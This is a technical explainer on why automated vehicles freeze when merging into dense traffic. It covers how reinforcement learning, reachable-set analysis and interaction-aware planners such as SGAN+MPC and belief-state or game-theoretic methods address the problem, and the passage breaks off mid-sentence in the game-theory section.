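# Model-free reinforcement learning for driving through dense traffic where no obstacle-free trajectory exists

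## The merging task and the terms needed to follow it

To merge into dense traffic, an automated vehicle must enter a lane whose cars follow one another too closely to leave room for it. People do this daily, mostly by edging towards the lane until another driver holds back. It is hard for software because there is no gap until another driver decides to make one. One approach is to let a program practise in simulated traffic and use a score for each attempt to improve its driving.

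In a typical case, a car is in the middle lane of a three-lane city street and has to turn left at the next junction, which it may do only from the left lane. The left lane is full of slow cars. Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) built a simulation around this scene in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In the simulation, every car is 4 metres long, and the drivers in the left lane want to travel at 2 to 5 metres per second, roughly jogging to cycling pace. The gap, or bumper-to-bumper distance between one car and the next, starts at between half a metre and 3 metres. The car that the software controls is called the ego-vehicle. The point by which it must have changed lanes is called the dead end, and is 5 to 40 metres ahead.

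No gap in that lane is long enough for the ego-vehicle. A 2-metre gap has to double before a 4-metre car fits, even with no space to spare. If the driver at the back of the gap slows to 1 metre per second less than the car in front, the gap reaches 4 metres after two seconds. In that time, an ego-vehicle moving at 3 metres per second uses up 6 metres of its road. It also cannot wait for the traffic to pass, because Saxena and colleagues arranged each run so that cars occupy the target lane for the whole 40 seconds allowed.

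Other studies use a different kind of dead end. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, put a broken-down car in the ego-vehicle's lane. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, used a ramp that joins the main road at one fixed point. The ramp is an easier control problem because the ego-vehicle only has to choose its speed. On a street with 40 metres in which to merge, it also has to steer and choose where to merge.

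### How a driving system divides the work

Conventional driving software works in stages. Perception turns data from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will be over the next few seconds. In the simplest forecast, every object keeps its current speed and direction. Planning then looks for a trajectory for the ego-vehicle, and control converts that trajectory into acceleration and steering.

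A trajectory is a path with a time attached to every point. The times matter because two cars can safely pass over the same patch of road at different times. For example, a lane change that would cause a collision if it began now may be safe if it begins two seconds later.

*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 works on trajectory planning. Some planners grow a tree of randomly sampled positions, some search a graph, and some solve an optimisation problem again at every step. Many use a predict-then-plan approach, in which they obtain a forecast of the other cars' motion and then search for an ego trajectory that avoids those cars. In the merging scene, the forecast shows no gap opening in the left lane, so the search finds no trajectory and the vehicle stops or hesitates, which roboticists call freezing. An interaction-aware planner tries to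 avoid freezing by modelling how other drivers will react to the ego-vehicle's motion. *Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Maneuver in Dense Traffic based on Model Predictive Control* (Bae, Saxena and colleagues, 2019) describes one built for a very similar scene.

A policy, which is a function from what the vehicle observes to what it does next, can replace the planner. Designs differ in how much of the rest of the chain the policy also replaces. Saxena and colleagues assume that the neighbouring cars' positions are already known from perception, and their policy sets how fast the acceleration and the steering angle change, which is close to the level of the pedals and the wheel. The policy in the 2020 study by Bouton and colleagues works at a higher level, choosing a desired speed and a lane twice a second and leaving the motion, and any emergency braking, to a separate controller. Neither system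 has a component that forecasts other cars' trajectories.

### Reinforcement learning in the merging scene

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error rather than from examples of correct driving. It acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts itself to make higher scores more likely.

An episode is one trial run. In Saxena and colleagues' simulation, an episode fails if the ego-vehicle hits another car, leaves the road, runs out of room before the dead end or uses up its 40 seconds. It succeeds if the ego-vehicle changes lanes and then stays in the new lane for 5 seconds without mishap. The simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds, so an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

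The state is the full description of the scene at one step, including each car's position and speed and how willing its driver is to give way. The observation is the part of the state that the ego-vehicle can sense. An action is what the policy sets at that step. In the ramp study, for instance, the seven possible actions are all changes to the acceleration, including a hard brake. After the action, the world moves to a new state and the program receives a reward, which is a single number.

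The ramp study also has the simplest reward: +1 for reaching a point 50 metres beyond the merge, −1 for a collision and nothing otherwise. To make the program hurry, Bouton and colleagues rely on a discount factor, written γ and set to 0.95, which shrinks a reward for every step that passes before it arrives. The quantity to maximise is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next one, and so on. Reaching the goal after 20 steps is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. After 40 steps it is worth about 0.13.

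Small changes in these numbers can greatly affect how much crash risk the program accepts. Suppose that an attempt to merge ends after 20 steps, either at the goal or in a crash, and that it succeeds with probability p. Its expected score is 0.36p − 0.36(1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than one half. Standing still for ever scores zero. If those were the only two options, a program that maximised this reward would attempt the merge even with a 45 per cent chance of a crash. That risk is unacceptable on a street, so a designer who cares more about collisions than about delay has to write that preference into the reward or enforce it some other way.

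The value of a situation is the discounted sum that the program can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. Both studies by Bouton and colleagues have a neural network estimate a slightly finer quantity, Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Whenever the program takes a step, it compares its old estimate with what it has just found out:

error = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

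The next state is s′, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the ego-vehicle moves a little closer to the lane line, an action with an estimated value of 0.30. The reward for that step is 0, but the driver behind the gap slows down, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 0.40, or 0.38 after discounting by one step. The old estimate was therefore 0.08 too low, and the program adjusts the network's parameters so that the estimate rises by some fraction of that error. Over millions of steps, the reward for a successful merge raises the estimated values of the early moves that made it possible. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q. Saxena and colleagues instead adjust the policy itself, using a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more probable if it tends to come before high scores.

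### What the ego-vehicle cannot see

Two drivers in the left lane can be at the same distance and speed, yet one will brake for the ego-vehicle while the other closes the gap. Sensors measure position and speed but not the drivers' intentions, which determine whether a merge will work in this scene. This is called partial observability because the observation leaves out part of the state that affects what happens next.

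In the ramp study, each simulated driver has a hidden cooperativeness value between 0 and 1. A driver at 1 slows for a merging car that looks likely to arrive first, while a driver at 0 ignores the car until it has reached the merge point. The ego-vehicle can keep a belief about each driver, which is a probability that the driver will yield, revised with new evidence. Suppose it starts at even odds that the driver behind the gap will yield, then detects a slight slowing that is three times as likely from a yielding driver as from an unyielding one. The belief rises from one half to three quarters. Bouton and colleagues give the policy these probabilities along with the positions and speeds. Their filter simplifies the problem by treating every driver as either fully cooperative or not cooperative at all, although the simulated drivers can fall in between.

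The alternative is to give the policy only what the ego-vehicle can sense at the moment and have it learn through training how to act. Saxena and colleagues do this because, they argue, the behaviour of other drivers cannot be known reliably. With either approach, an action can serve two purposes. Moving half a metre towards the left lane advances the merge and also prompts a response that shows what kind of driver is behind the gap.

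### Model-free does not mean simulator-free

In reinforcement learning, "model" means a model of the environment. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a chapter of a 2018 introduction to the field, defines this as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. In the merging scene, it would predict such things as what the driver behind the gap will do if the ego-vehicle moves left now. A model-based method uses these predictions to choose its actions. In model predictive control, for example, the program uses the model to plan the next few seconds, carries out only the first action and then plans again. The interaction-aware planner of Bae and colleagues works this way. While driving, it tests many candidate sequences of acceleration and steering against a neural network's forecast of how the neighbouring vehicles would respond.

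A model-free method does not require answers to such questions. The error formula above contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state, all taken from the program's experience, and no function that predicts any of them.

All of the merging studies train their model-free policies in a simulator. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) point out in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads. The simulator contains rules for how cars move and when drivers yield, and those rules are a model in the everyday sense. The method is still called model-free because the program learns by acting in the simulator and does not use it to look ahead and compare options. After training, the simulator is no longer used, and the program drives by passing the current observation through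 the network. This takes little computation, which was much of the attraction for Bouton and colleagues, since the work of a planner that searches while driving can grow exponentially with the number of cars around it.

The boundary between model-free and model-based methods is partly a convention. OpenAI counts a method as model-based if the program first learns a model from experience and then trains its policy on experience generated by that model. A policy trained against simulated drivers that follow rules written by engineers counts as model-free, although its experience is just as artificial. The convention can hide the engineers' assumptions about drivers, which end up in the policy's parameters, where they are harder to inspect than in a planner's explicit forecast. If the simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones, the policy will have learned to rely on drivers yielding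 when real ones may not.

### From freezing robots to self-play

The problem first drew attention in robots moving among pedestrians. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how a mobile robot in a crowd stops when it judges every way forward unsafe. Trautman (2013) continued the work in a university dining hall at peak hours. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, he argued that people get through crowds by making room for one another, and that a planner has to take this into account. Shen and colleagues still treat freezing as a current challenge in their 2026 survey.

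Four papers applied the idea to cars between June 2019 and May 2020, all linked to the Honda Research Institute in the United States. Alireza Nakhaei and Kikuo Fujimura, both at Honda when the series began, co-authored all four with partners at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Bouton and colleagues trained a policy by model-free reinforcement learning in two of the papers, as did Saxena and colleagues in a third. Saxena completed that paper during an internship at Honda, and it appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2020. In the fourth, Bae and colleagues kept a planner and improved its forecasts.

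In February 2025 a team at Apple scaled up training with Gigaflow, a simulator for self-play, in which copies of the policy being trained drive all the other vehicles. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it to train a single network over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. Intentions are still hidden, since each driver observes its neighbours' positions and speeds but not their goals or driving styles. Merging is now one of many situations a vehicle meets on its way across a map, rather than a separate task.

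Several groups took up self-play in 2026. In June, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues combined it with a small amount of human driving data (*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026). *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), also from June, cites the merging study by Saxena and colleagues. *TerraZero* (2026), from July, trains at large scale without human demonstrations. In August, Sisask and colleagues reported on policies trained on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they intend to run them on a real vehicle. *SHRED* (2026), from October, trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together and gives each type its own way of moving and its own rewards.

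## Why a search for a collision-free path fails in dense traffic

A planner must choose where the car will be at every moment of the next few seconds, so it searches a space with two axes for the road surface and one for time. A parked car fills an upright column in that space because it covers the same patch of road at every moment, while a moving car fills a slanted one. Once the planner has a forecast for a car, that car's column is fixed, so *An Overtaking Trajectory Planning Framework Based on Spatio-temporal Topology* (2024) treats the trajectories of other vehicles as static obstacles. The columns together form the forbidden volume, and an ego trajectory is a line through the same space that must avoid this volume.

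The remaining free space falls into separate regions. *Partitioning of the Free Space-Time for On-Road Navigation of Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Altché and de La Fortelle, 2018) divides it so that each region describes a position relative to other cars, such as "behind this car and ahead of that one". Its method searches for a route from region to region, then computes the exact trajectory. When the ego-vehicle has to turn left, the search can succeed only if there is a region between two successive cars in the left lane that the ego-vehicle can reach before the dead end.

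### A gap that stays 2.7 metres long

Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets*, give a formula for the free part of a lane. They take the stretch that each car occupies at a given time, extend it at both ends by half the ego-vehicle's length plus a minimum distance, and remove it from the lane. The centre of the ego-vehicle may be anywhere in what is left. For a single gap, this comes to

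free length = gap − length of the ego-vehicle − 2 × minimum distance

Suppose the cars in the left lane are 4 metres long and travel at 3 metres per second with gaps of 2.7 metres. The ego-vehicle is also 4 metres long and must keep half a metre clear at each end, so it needs a gap of 5 metres. The free length is 2.7 − 5 = −2.3 metres. If each car is extended to account for the space the ego-vehicle needs, the cars overlap and leave no free position between them.

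If every car is forecast to hold its speed, the cars at both ends of the gap advance 3 metres per second and the gap stays 2.7 metres long. A longer planning horizon or a finer search therefore cannot find a free position in the lane. Removing the half-metre margins does not help either, because the gap is shorter than the car.

The gap widens if the driver behind it, the follower, brakes at 1 metre per second squared for one second and then holds the new speed of 2 metres per second. While braking, the follower falls half a metre further behind the car in front, so the gap is 3.2 metres long after one second. It then grows by 1 metre per second and reaches 5 metres 2.8 seconds after the braking began. By then, an ego-vehicle that keeps pace at 3 metres per second has used 8.4 metres of road. The braking is gentle, but the next car back has to slow down too. If it continued at 3 metres per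 second, it would run into the follower 3.2 seconds after the braking began.

Constant-speed forecasts sometimes contain an opening. With the front car at 3.5 metres per second and the follower at 3, the forecast gap reaches 5 metres after 4.6 seconds, and a planner can find it. If the speeds are swapped, the follower drives through the car in front after 5.4 seconds in the forecast. Whether the planner finds an opening therefore depends on small speed differences at the moment of forecasting, not on whether another driver would let the ego-vehicle in.

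### How planners report that they found nothing

A search-based planner lays a grid of positions and times over the road, deletes every connection that passes through forbidden volume, and searches the rest for a route. It fails when no remaining route reaches the target lane. *STITCHER* (2025), which presents a planner of this kind for flying robots, uses the term "graph disconnection" for this failure.

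Sampling-based planners try randomly chosen motions, and there is always another to try. Given enough time, they will find a plan if one exists, but *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) points out that they can run forever if none exists. In practice, a time limit ends the search. Some road planners instead generate a limited batch of candidate trajectories. The planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) discards any candidate that overlaps another car's forecast position at the same moment. Next to the 2.7-metre gap, it would discard every candidate that ends in the left lane and keep those that stay in the middle lane.

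An optimisation-based planner improves a rough trajectory step by step under constraints, including a minimum distance to every other car. If no trajectory meets all the constraints, the solver stops without a valid answer. To avoid this, some designers let the solver violate a constraint but heavily penalise the amount of violation, called the slack. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) does this for a robot that balances on a ball. Its planning problem then always has a solution, and a slack above zero indicates that the solver could not meet the original constraints.

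The vehicle still needs a fallback when the search finds no path. The system in *Mosaic* (2026) makes an emergency stop when none of its proposed trajectories passes verification. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) offers several fallbacks for a solver that runs out of time, including a still-valid part of the previous plan and a trajectory that stops the car. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a motorway planner that treats a lane change as a request and keeps the car in its lane if the change is infeasible or unsafe. Lane keeping makes the failure easy to miss, because the planner logs a valid trajectory in every cycle while the car approaches its turn in the wrong lane.

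A planner can fail even when a collision-free path exists. *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP for Certified Nonholonomic Motion Planning* (2026) compares several solvers on 820 manoeuvring problems. The best solved 818. Three others, using the same corridors and safety margins, solved 770, 718 and 700, so each failed on dozens of problems that had a solution.

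In *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Söntges and Althoff compute a set that is certain to contain every state the car could reach without a collision. To make sure the set leaves none out, they give the simulated car abilities that no real car has, such as accelerating sideways as hard as it brakes, and shrink it to a disc that fits inside its outline. If the set is empty at some moment, this proves that no collision-free trajectory exists, but a nonempty set does not prove that one does.

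In the merging scene, the ego-vehicle can usually stay in its own lane, so the test should consider only the part of the set that lies in the left lane. The disc also understates the space the car needs. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the disc is 1.8 metres across and would fit in a 2.7-metre gap, which is too short for the car itself. The lane formula of Kochdumper and Bak uses the car's full length and determines whether the car can merge, as long as the car has to end up parallel to the lane.

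### What "no obstacle-free trajectory exists" means

"No obstacle-free trajectory exists" means that, for a given forecast of the other cars' motion, every trajectory the ego-vehicle can drive to reach the target lane before the dead end overlaps one of those cars at some moment. Any proof of this holds only for that forecast, because the planner varies the ego trajectory and holds the others' motion fixed. If their motion can also vary, a collision-free joint motion can exist in the same scene. In the example, the ego-vehicle keeps pace with the gap, the follower slows to 2 metres per second, the cars behind slow in turn, and the ego-vehicle moves in after about three seconds.

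Whether the vehicle can enter the traffic depends on whether another driver will yield, not just on whether one could brake, since nearly all of them could. If nobody will yield, a planner that finds no path is correct, and the vehicle should wait for a longer gap or miss the turn and take another route. Freezing is a fault only when the vehicle stays put although another driver would have made room.

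The vehicle also does not have to commit to one trajectory in advance. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) argues for planning a strategy, in which later motion depends on what the vehicle observes on the way. A fixed trajectory has to avoid every place where the other cars might be, and those places soon cover the road. With a strategy, the vehicle can, for example, edge towards the line, then enter the left lane if the follower slows and move back otherwise. Each branch can be safe even though no single trajectory into the left lane is safe whatever the follower does.

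### Why better forecasts do not cure freezing

A search for a collision-free path may fail because forecasts of other cars' positions are uncertain. The uncertainty grows the further ahead a planner looks, and planners compensate with larger safety margins. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026), for example, increases the safe distance in proportion to the standard deviation of the predicted position. A few seconds into the forecast, the enlarged obstacles can block the whole road, which roboticists call an uncertainty explosion. If this were the root of the problem, more precise forecasts would solve it.

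Trautman and Krause argued in 2010 that forecast uncertainty is not the root cause of freezing, and Trautman set out the reasoning step by step in his thesis. Suppose the planner knows the exact future path of every pedestrian. The cost of a robot path is its length plus penalties for collisions, and because the pedestrians' paths are fixed, the planner can lower the cost only by changing the robot's path. As more pedestrians are added to the same space, their paths cover more of it, and the cost of the best robot path rises without limit. Uncertainty makes this worse, since each pedestrian might also be in places that the exact path left clear. Even perfect forecasts would therefore not stop the planner from freezing in a dense enough crowd.

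Uncertainty in the forecast makes a collision-free path harder to find on average, but not in every scene. A vague forecast that allows some chance of an opening can make a scene appear more passable than an exact forecast that rules the opening out. But the search can fail even without uncertainty. In the example of the 2.7-metre gap, there is no crowd and the forecast is exact, and the free length is still negative.

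A "perfect" forecast here means one that is perfect for each person or car taken separately, as if the robot had no effect on them. In the merging scene, the forecast is correct as long as the ego-vehicle stays in its lane, because nobody has a reason to brake. The gap stays at 2.7 metres, and every new observation confirms the forecast. It would be wrong only if the ego-vehicle moved over, which the planner never tries.

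Trautman's 488 dining-hall runs support the argument. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner. Besides stopping, such a planner steers the robot all the way around people walking shoulder to shoulder, even if they would have let it through. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of the way. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) reports that several other groups have reproduced the freezing problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) accepts the uncertainty explosion as one cause but agrees that perfect individual forecasts would not remove the problem.

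### How far the argument carries over to cars

Lanes make it easier to block a vehicle completely. On an open floor, a robot can often go around pedestrians. *Frozone* (2020) uses this freedom to steer a robot away from spots where pedestrians are about to hem it in, which reduces freezing at densities of up to one person per square metre without relying on anyone's cooperation. A car that must turn left from the left lane cannot avoid that lane. The lane is closed as soon as every gap in it is shorter than 5 metres, so traffic does not have to keep getting denser to block the car.

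A car also cannot step sideways. In the vehicle model that Saxena and colleagues use, it moves sideways only by driving forwards at an angle. At 3 metres per second and 10 degrees to the lane, its sideways speed is about half a metre per second, and at a standstill it is zero. Unlike a pedestrian who stops in a crowd, a car that stops because the lane is blocked has to start moving forwards again before it can move into the next opening.

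The analogy is weakest on right of way. People in a dining hall make room for one another and nobody has priority, whereas a driver already in the left lane generally has priority over one who wants to enter it, and can refuse to make room without doing anything wrong. The argument that fixed forecasts can rule out every path, however accurate they are, is geometric and applies to cars almost unchanged. But whether other drivers will make room depends on how people drive in a particular place, which trials with pedestrians cannot establish.

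The fault can also occur outside dense traffic. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) traces it to misjudging how willing people are to share space, and gives a car creeping across an intersection as an example. The paper cites trials in which performance became three times worse at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, although robots stopped completely only at the upper end. In the paper's own example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door wide enough for both. A predict-then-plan robot expects the pedestrian to walk straight through without moving over, so it dodges unnecessarily. A car with the same fault may hesitate or swerve without ever stopping.

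### Checking less of the trajectory

An engineer who cannot change the forecasts can still check less of the planned trajectory against them. Saxena and colleagues tried this with a conventional planner that computed a 6-second trajectory into the target lane and checked part of it for collisions. If the check succeeded, the car drove the first step; otherwise it braked fully. They varied how much the planner checked, from the first state alone to the whole trajectory. The car drove aggressively and hit other vehicles when the planner checked too little, and froze when it checked too much. Even the two best variants, one checking a quarter of the trajectory and the other checking half, failed in most runs.

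Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, are centred in adjacent lanes 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 1.7 metres between their sides. An ego-vehicle that drifts across at half a metre per second closes that gap in 3.4 seconds. Checking all 6 seconds of the planned trajectory reveals the overlap immediately, so the car brakes before it has left the middle of its lane, and no driver in the left lane has any reason to slow down. Checking only the first 1.5 seconds reveals nothing until the cars are 75 centimetres apart, by which time the ego-vehicle has visibly moved over and the follower may have started to yield. Checking only the first state gives no warning until the cars are almost touching.

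The shorter check leaves the forecast unchanged and ignores its later seconds. If the follower yields, the forecast for those seconds is wrong, and ignoring it lets the car merge. If the follower does not yield, the forecast is right, and ignoring it causes a collision. No fixed setting suits both drivers, and a planner whose forecast does not depend on the ego-vehicle's own motion cannot distinguish between them.

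Soft constraints lead to the same trade-off. *STITCHER* reports that a rival planner, which only penalised collisions, collided significantly more often in a test environment with narrow corridors. The strict planner never collided, and its only failure was not finding a path. A planner can also assume that other drivers obey traffic law, which shrinks the regions their cars might enter. As *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* notes, the planner can then guarantee only that it will not be at fault in a collision. This assumption would not open the 2.7-metre gap, because a constant-speed forecast already leaves each car only one possible path.

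### Recognising the failure

Conrad and Schildbach study hazards that arise even when every component works as intended. Freezing in dense traffic is one such hazard, so an engineer should not expect an error message. A better way to find it is to replay a failed merge and change one input at a time. This is practical in a system like theirs, where separately developed modules send the planner, every 50 milliseconds, a list of surrounding objects with a 6-second forecast for each.

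| Change to the replayed scene | Likely cause if a merging trajectory now appears |
|---|---|
| Replace the detected cars with hand-measured positions and sizes | Perception reported cars that were absent, misplaced or too long |
| Allow more computing time, a finer grid or a different starting trajectory | The planner missed a trajectory that existed |
| Reduce the margins to distances that human drivers accept | The planner's settings were too cautious for this traffic |
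| Replace the forecasts with the motion that the recording shows | The forecasts were poor |
| Let the follower brake gently for a second | The forecast left out the follower's possible reaction |

The last row is meaningful only if the lane is still blocked after the earlier changes. Margins need particular scrutiny because they can rule out driving that is possible in practice. In *DRIVE* (2025), an optimiser classified a stretch of recorded traffic as infeasible because one car had spent too long within 10 metres of the car in front, even though someone had driven that way. With gaps of 2.7 metres, the same margin would rule out even staying in lane.

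The free length in the target lane is easy to calculate and shows whether the search failed or the lane was blocked. If it is positive for long enough, at a place the car can reach, and the planner still found no path, the search or the solver needs fixing. If it is negative throughout, improving the search will not help. Traffic density is also easy to check and helps separate the causes, because faulty perception and a badly tuned solver also spoil merges into 10-metre gaps, whereas a blocked lane stops being a problem once the gaps are longer than the ego-vehicle needs.

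A forecasting module can score very well on recordings of failed merges. In these recordings, the ego-vehicle stays in its lane, so other drivers have no reason to yield and the gap stays closed, as forecast. Accurate forecasts combined with repeated failures to merge are a sign that the planner is freezing, but an engineer who sees only the accuracy score may look for the fault elsewhere.

The replay with a braking follower shows that the car could have merged if the driver behind had yielded, but not whether that driver would have done so. To tell freezing from a justified wait, the engineer needs to know what human drivers do at the same spot, with similar gaps and a similar distance to the turn. The planner is at fault if most of them merge within a few seconds, but not if they also wait or drive on to the next junction.

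## Planners that predict how other drivers will react

An interaction-aware planner still searches for a safe trajectory, but its forecast of other drivers depends on the ego-vehicle's own motion. It can predict that the follower will hold its speed if the ego-vehicle stays in its lane and slow down if the ego-vehicle starts to move over. The gap then opens in some of the predicted futures, and an ordinary search can find it.

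Planning with predictions of how other drivers will react is the main alternative to learning a policy. It keeps much of what engineers like about planners, including explicit limits and a plan they can read before the car carries it out. Its success depends on how accurate the predictions are.

### Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's remedy for freezing in 2010 was a method called interacting Gaussian processes. It begins with a separate forecast for each person and one for the robot. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, here a probability distribution over whole paths, which narrows as the tracker records more of the movement. The robot's own distribution favours paths that end at its goal. The method multiplies the separate distributions together, then multiplies the result by a factor ψ that penalises closeness:

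p(all paths together) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(path of person 1) × p(path of person 2) × …

This is a joint density, which assigns a probability to every combination of paths. The factor ψ is a product with one term for each pair and each moment:

1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²)

d is the distance between the two at that moment, h sets how far the penalty reaches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. With α at 0.9, 2h² at 1 and distances in metres, a pair 3 metres apart contributes a factor of 0.96 and a pair 1 metre apart contributes 0.67. If the distances stay the same for ten successive moments, the products are 0.63 and 0.02.

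The program picks the most probable combination, moves the robot one step along its path in that combination, then repeats the process with new observations. It can choose a path through the crowd because the density includes combinations in which people step slightly aside.

In a small version of the merge, suppose that the follower, taken alone, holds its speed with probability 0.9 and slows with probability 0.1. The ego-vehicle, also taken alone, merges now with probability 0.95 and stays in its lane with probability 0.05. Let ψ be 0.02 if the ego-vehicle merges in front of a follower that holds its speed, and 1 otherwise.

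| Follower | Ego-vehicle | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Merges | 0.1 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.095 |
| Holds its speed | Stays | 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045 |
| Holds its speed | Merges | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.017 |
| Slows | Stays | 0.1 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.005 |

The most probable combination is a merge in front of a yielding driver. Once the four products are scaled to add up to one, the follower slows with probability 0.62 instead of 0.1, although nothing about the follower has changed. The factor ψ makes near-collisions improbable by assumption, so a strong enough preference for merging raises the forecast probability that the other driver gives way. This assumption is reasonable for people in a dining hall, who do step aside, but it may be false for a driver with right of way. An engineer would have to fit the numbers to recordings of real merges.

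*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reported the dining-hall experiment, which produced 488 completed runs from about 800 attempts. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. Overhead cameras tracked people, and the planner received only the five tracks most likely to collide with the robot. At first, people in the denser crowds hardly noticed the robot, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The team counted these runs as unsafe.

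The planner that forecast each person separately was unsafe in 63 per cent of its 126 runs. Interacting Gaussian processes were unsafe in 28 per cent of 89 runs, and an extended version, which allows each person several possible destinations, was unsafe in 19 per cent of 108. The separate-forecast planner also allowed for several destinations, while the basic interacting version did not, so modelling cooperation helped more than refining each person's forecast. The advantage disappeared above 0.8 people per square metre, where every autonomous planner consistently failed and human operators found the robot extremely hard to steer. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the nearby operator probably influenced the crowd.

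### One predicted reaction for each candidate manoeuvre

Bae and colleagues' planner, SGAN+MPC, applies the idea to lane changes. It combines model predictive control (MPC) with a social generative adversarial network (SGAN). SGAN is a recurrent network, originally developed for pedestrians, that uses the recent positions of everyone in a scene to forecast their next positions jointly.

The controller first draws 32 random sequences of acceleration and steering, each covering the next 2.8 seconds in steps of 0.4 seconds. For a merge to the left, it draws only leftward steering angles. At each step of a sequence, the network forecasts where the neighbouring cars will go in response, and the controller moves the simulated ego-vehicle forward. The controller discards any sequence in which the ego-vehicle comes too close to a neighbouring car's forecast position or passes the dead end.

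For each surviving sequence, the controller adds up penalties for distance from the target lane, departure from the desired speed, and hard or jerky control. The penalty for being outside the target lane is inversely proportional to the distance left before the dead end. The controller then carries out the first step of the sequence with the lowest total.

Bae and colleagues tested the controller with three kinds of forecast, running 100 simulations for each kind at each level of driver cooperation. When every driver was uncooperative, the controller merged within 40 seconds in 48 per cent of runs with constant-speed forecasts, 81 per cent with the network's forecasts and 89 per cent with perfect forecasts taken from the simulator's driver rules. When every driver was cooperative, the figures were 96, 99 and 99 per cent.

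The 96 per cent is surprising, since a constant-speed forecast assumes that other drivers won't yield. The short collision check probably explains it, by letting the car drift close enough to the line for the simulated drivers to respond. Even the uncooperative drivers must stop for a car already in their path, which helps explain why so many merges succeeded among them. A reaction model therefore helps most where drivers are reluctant to yield but will still brake to avoid a crash.

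The network's forecasts were also imprecise for such tight traffic. Even on its training data, they were wrong by 1.9 metres on average, while the simulated drivers keep a minimum distance of 1 to 3 metres. Among uncooperative drivers, the ego-vehicle's closest approach to another car averaged 0.30 metres with the network and 0.55 metres with perfect forecasts. No run ended in a collision, but Bae and colleagues say the controller cannot guarantee this, because it checks each sequence against the most probable reaction and a driver may react differently.

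### Probing before committing

A planner can instead consider several possible reactions and plan how to find out which one will occur. In belief-state planning, the state includes the planner's belief about the other driver as well as positions and speeds. The planner can search a tree that alternates between the ego-vehicle's possible actions and the driver's possible reactions. It updates its belief after each reaction on a branch, then works back from the ends of the tree to estimate the value of each possible first action.

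Suppose the follower is equally likely to be a yielding or an unyielding driver. A completed merge is worth 1, a merge in front of an unyielding driver −10, and staying put 0. Merging at once is worth 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. The ego-vehicle can also nudge towards the line at a cost of 0.05, merge if the follower slows, and move back otherwise. If yielding drivers slow in 90 per cent of cases and unyielding ones in 5 per cent, the nudge is worth

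0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 = 0.15

It is the best of the three options, although nobody wrote a rule telling the car to nudge.

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that makes a simulated car nudge into a person's lane to test that person's driving style. In simulation and in a user study, this revealed the style significantly better than watching passively. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended this work with a car that inched forward at an intersection to see whether it could go through.

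Such trees grow quickly. With three possible ego actions and two possible reactions, there are 6 branches per step and 7,776 after five steps. If three drivers may each react in two ways, there are 24 branches per step and almost 8 million after five. The result is also sensitive to the assumed reactions. If unyielding drivers slow for an unrelated reason in 10 per cent of cases instead of 5, the same plan has a value of −0.10 instead of 0.15. A deeper search based on the wrong figure would not reveal the mistake.

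### Treating the merge as a game

A planner can use game theory to derive a driver's reaction from what the driver wants. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) models the driver as choosing the available response to the ego-vehicle that has the highest reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and the distances to other cars and to the edges of the road. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the weights under which recorded human driving comes closest to optimal.

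In a full game, each side would reason about the other's reasoning, which takes too much computation and is a poor description of everyday driving. The planner therefore treats the ego-vehicle as the leader and the human as the follower:

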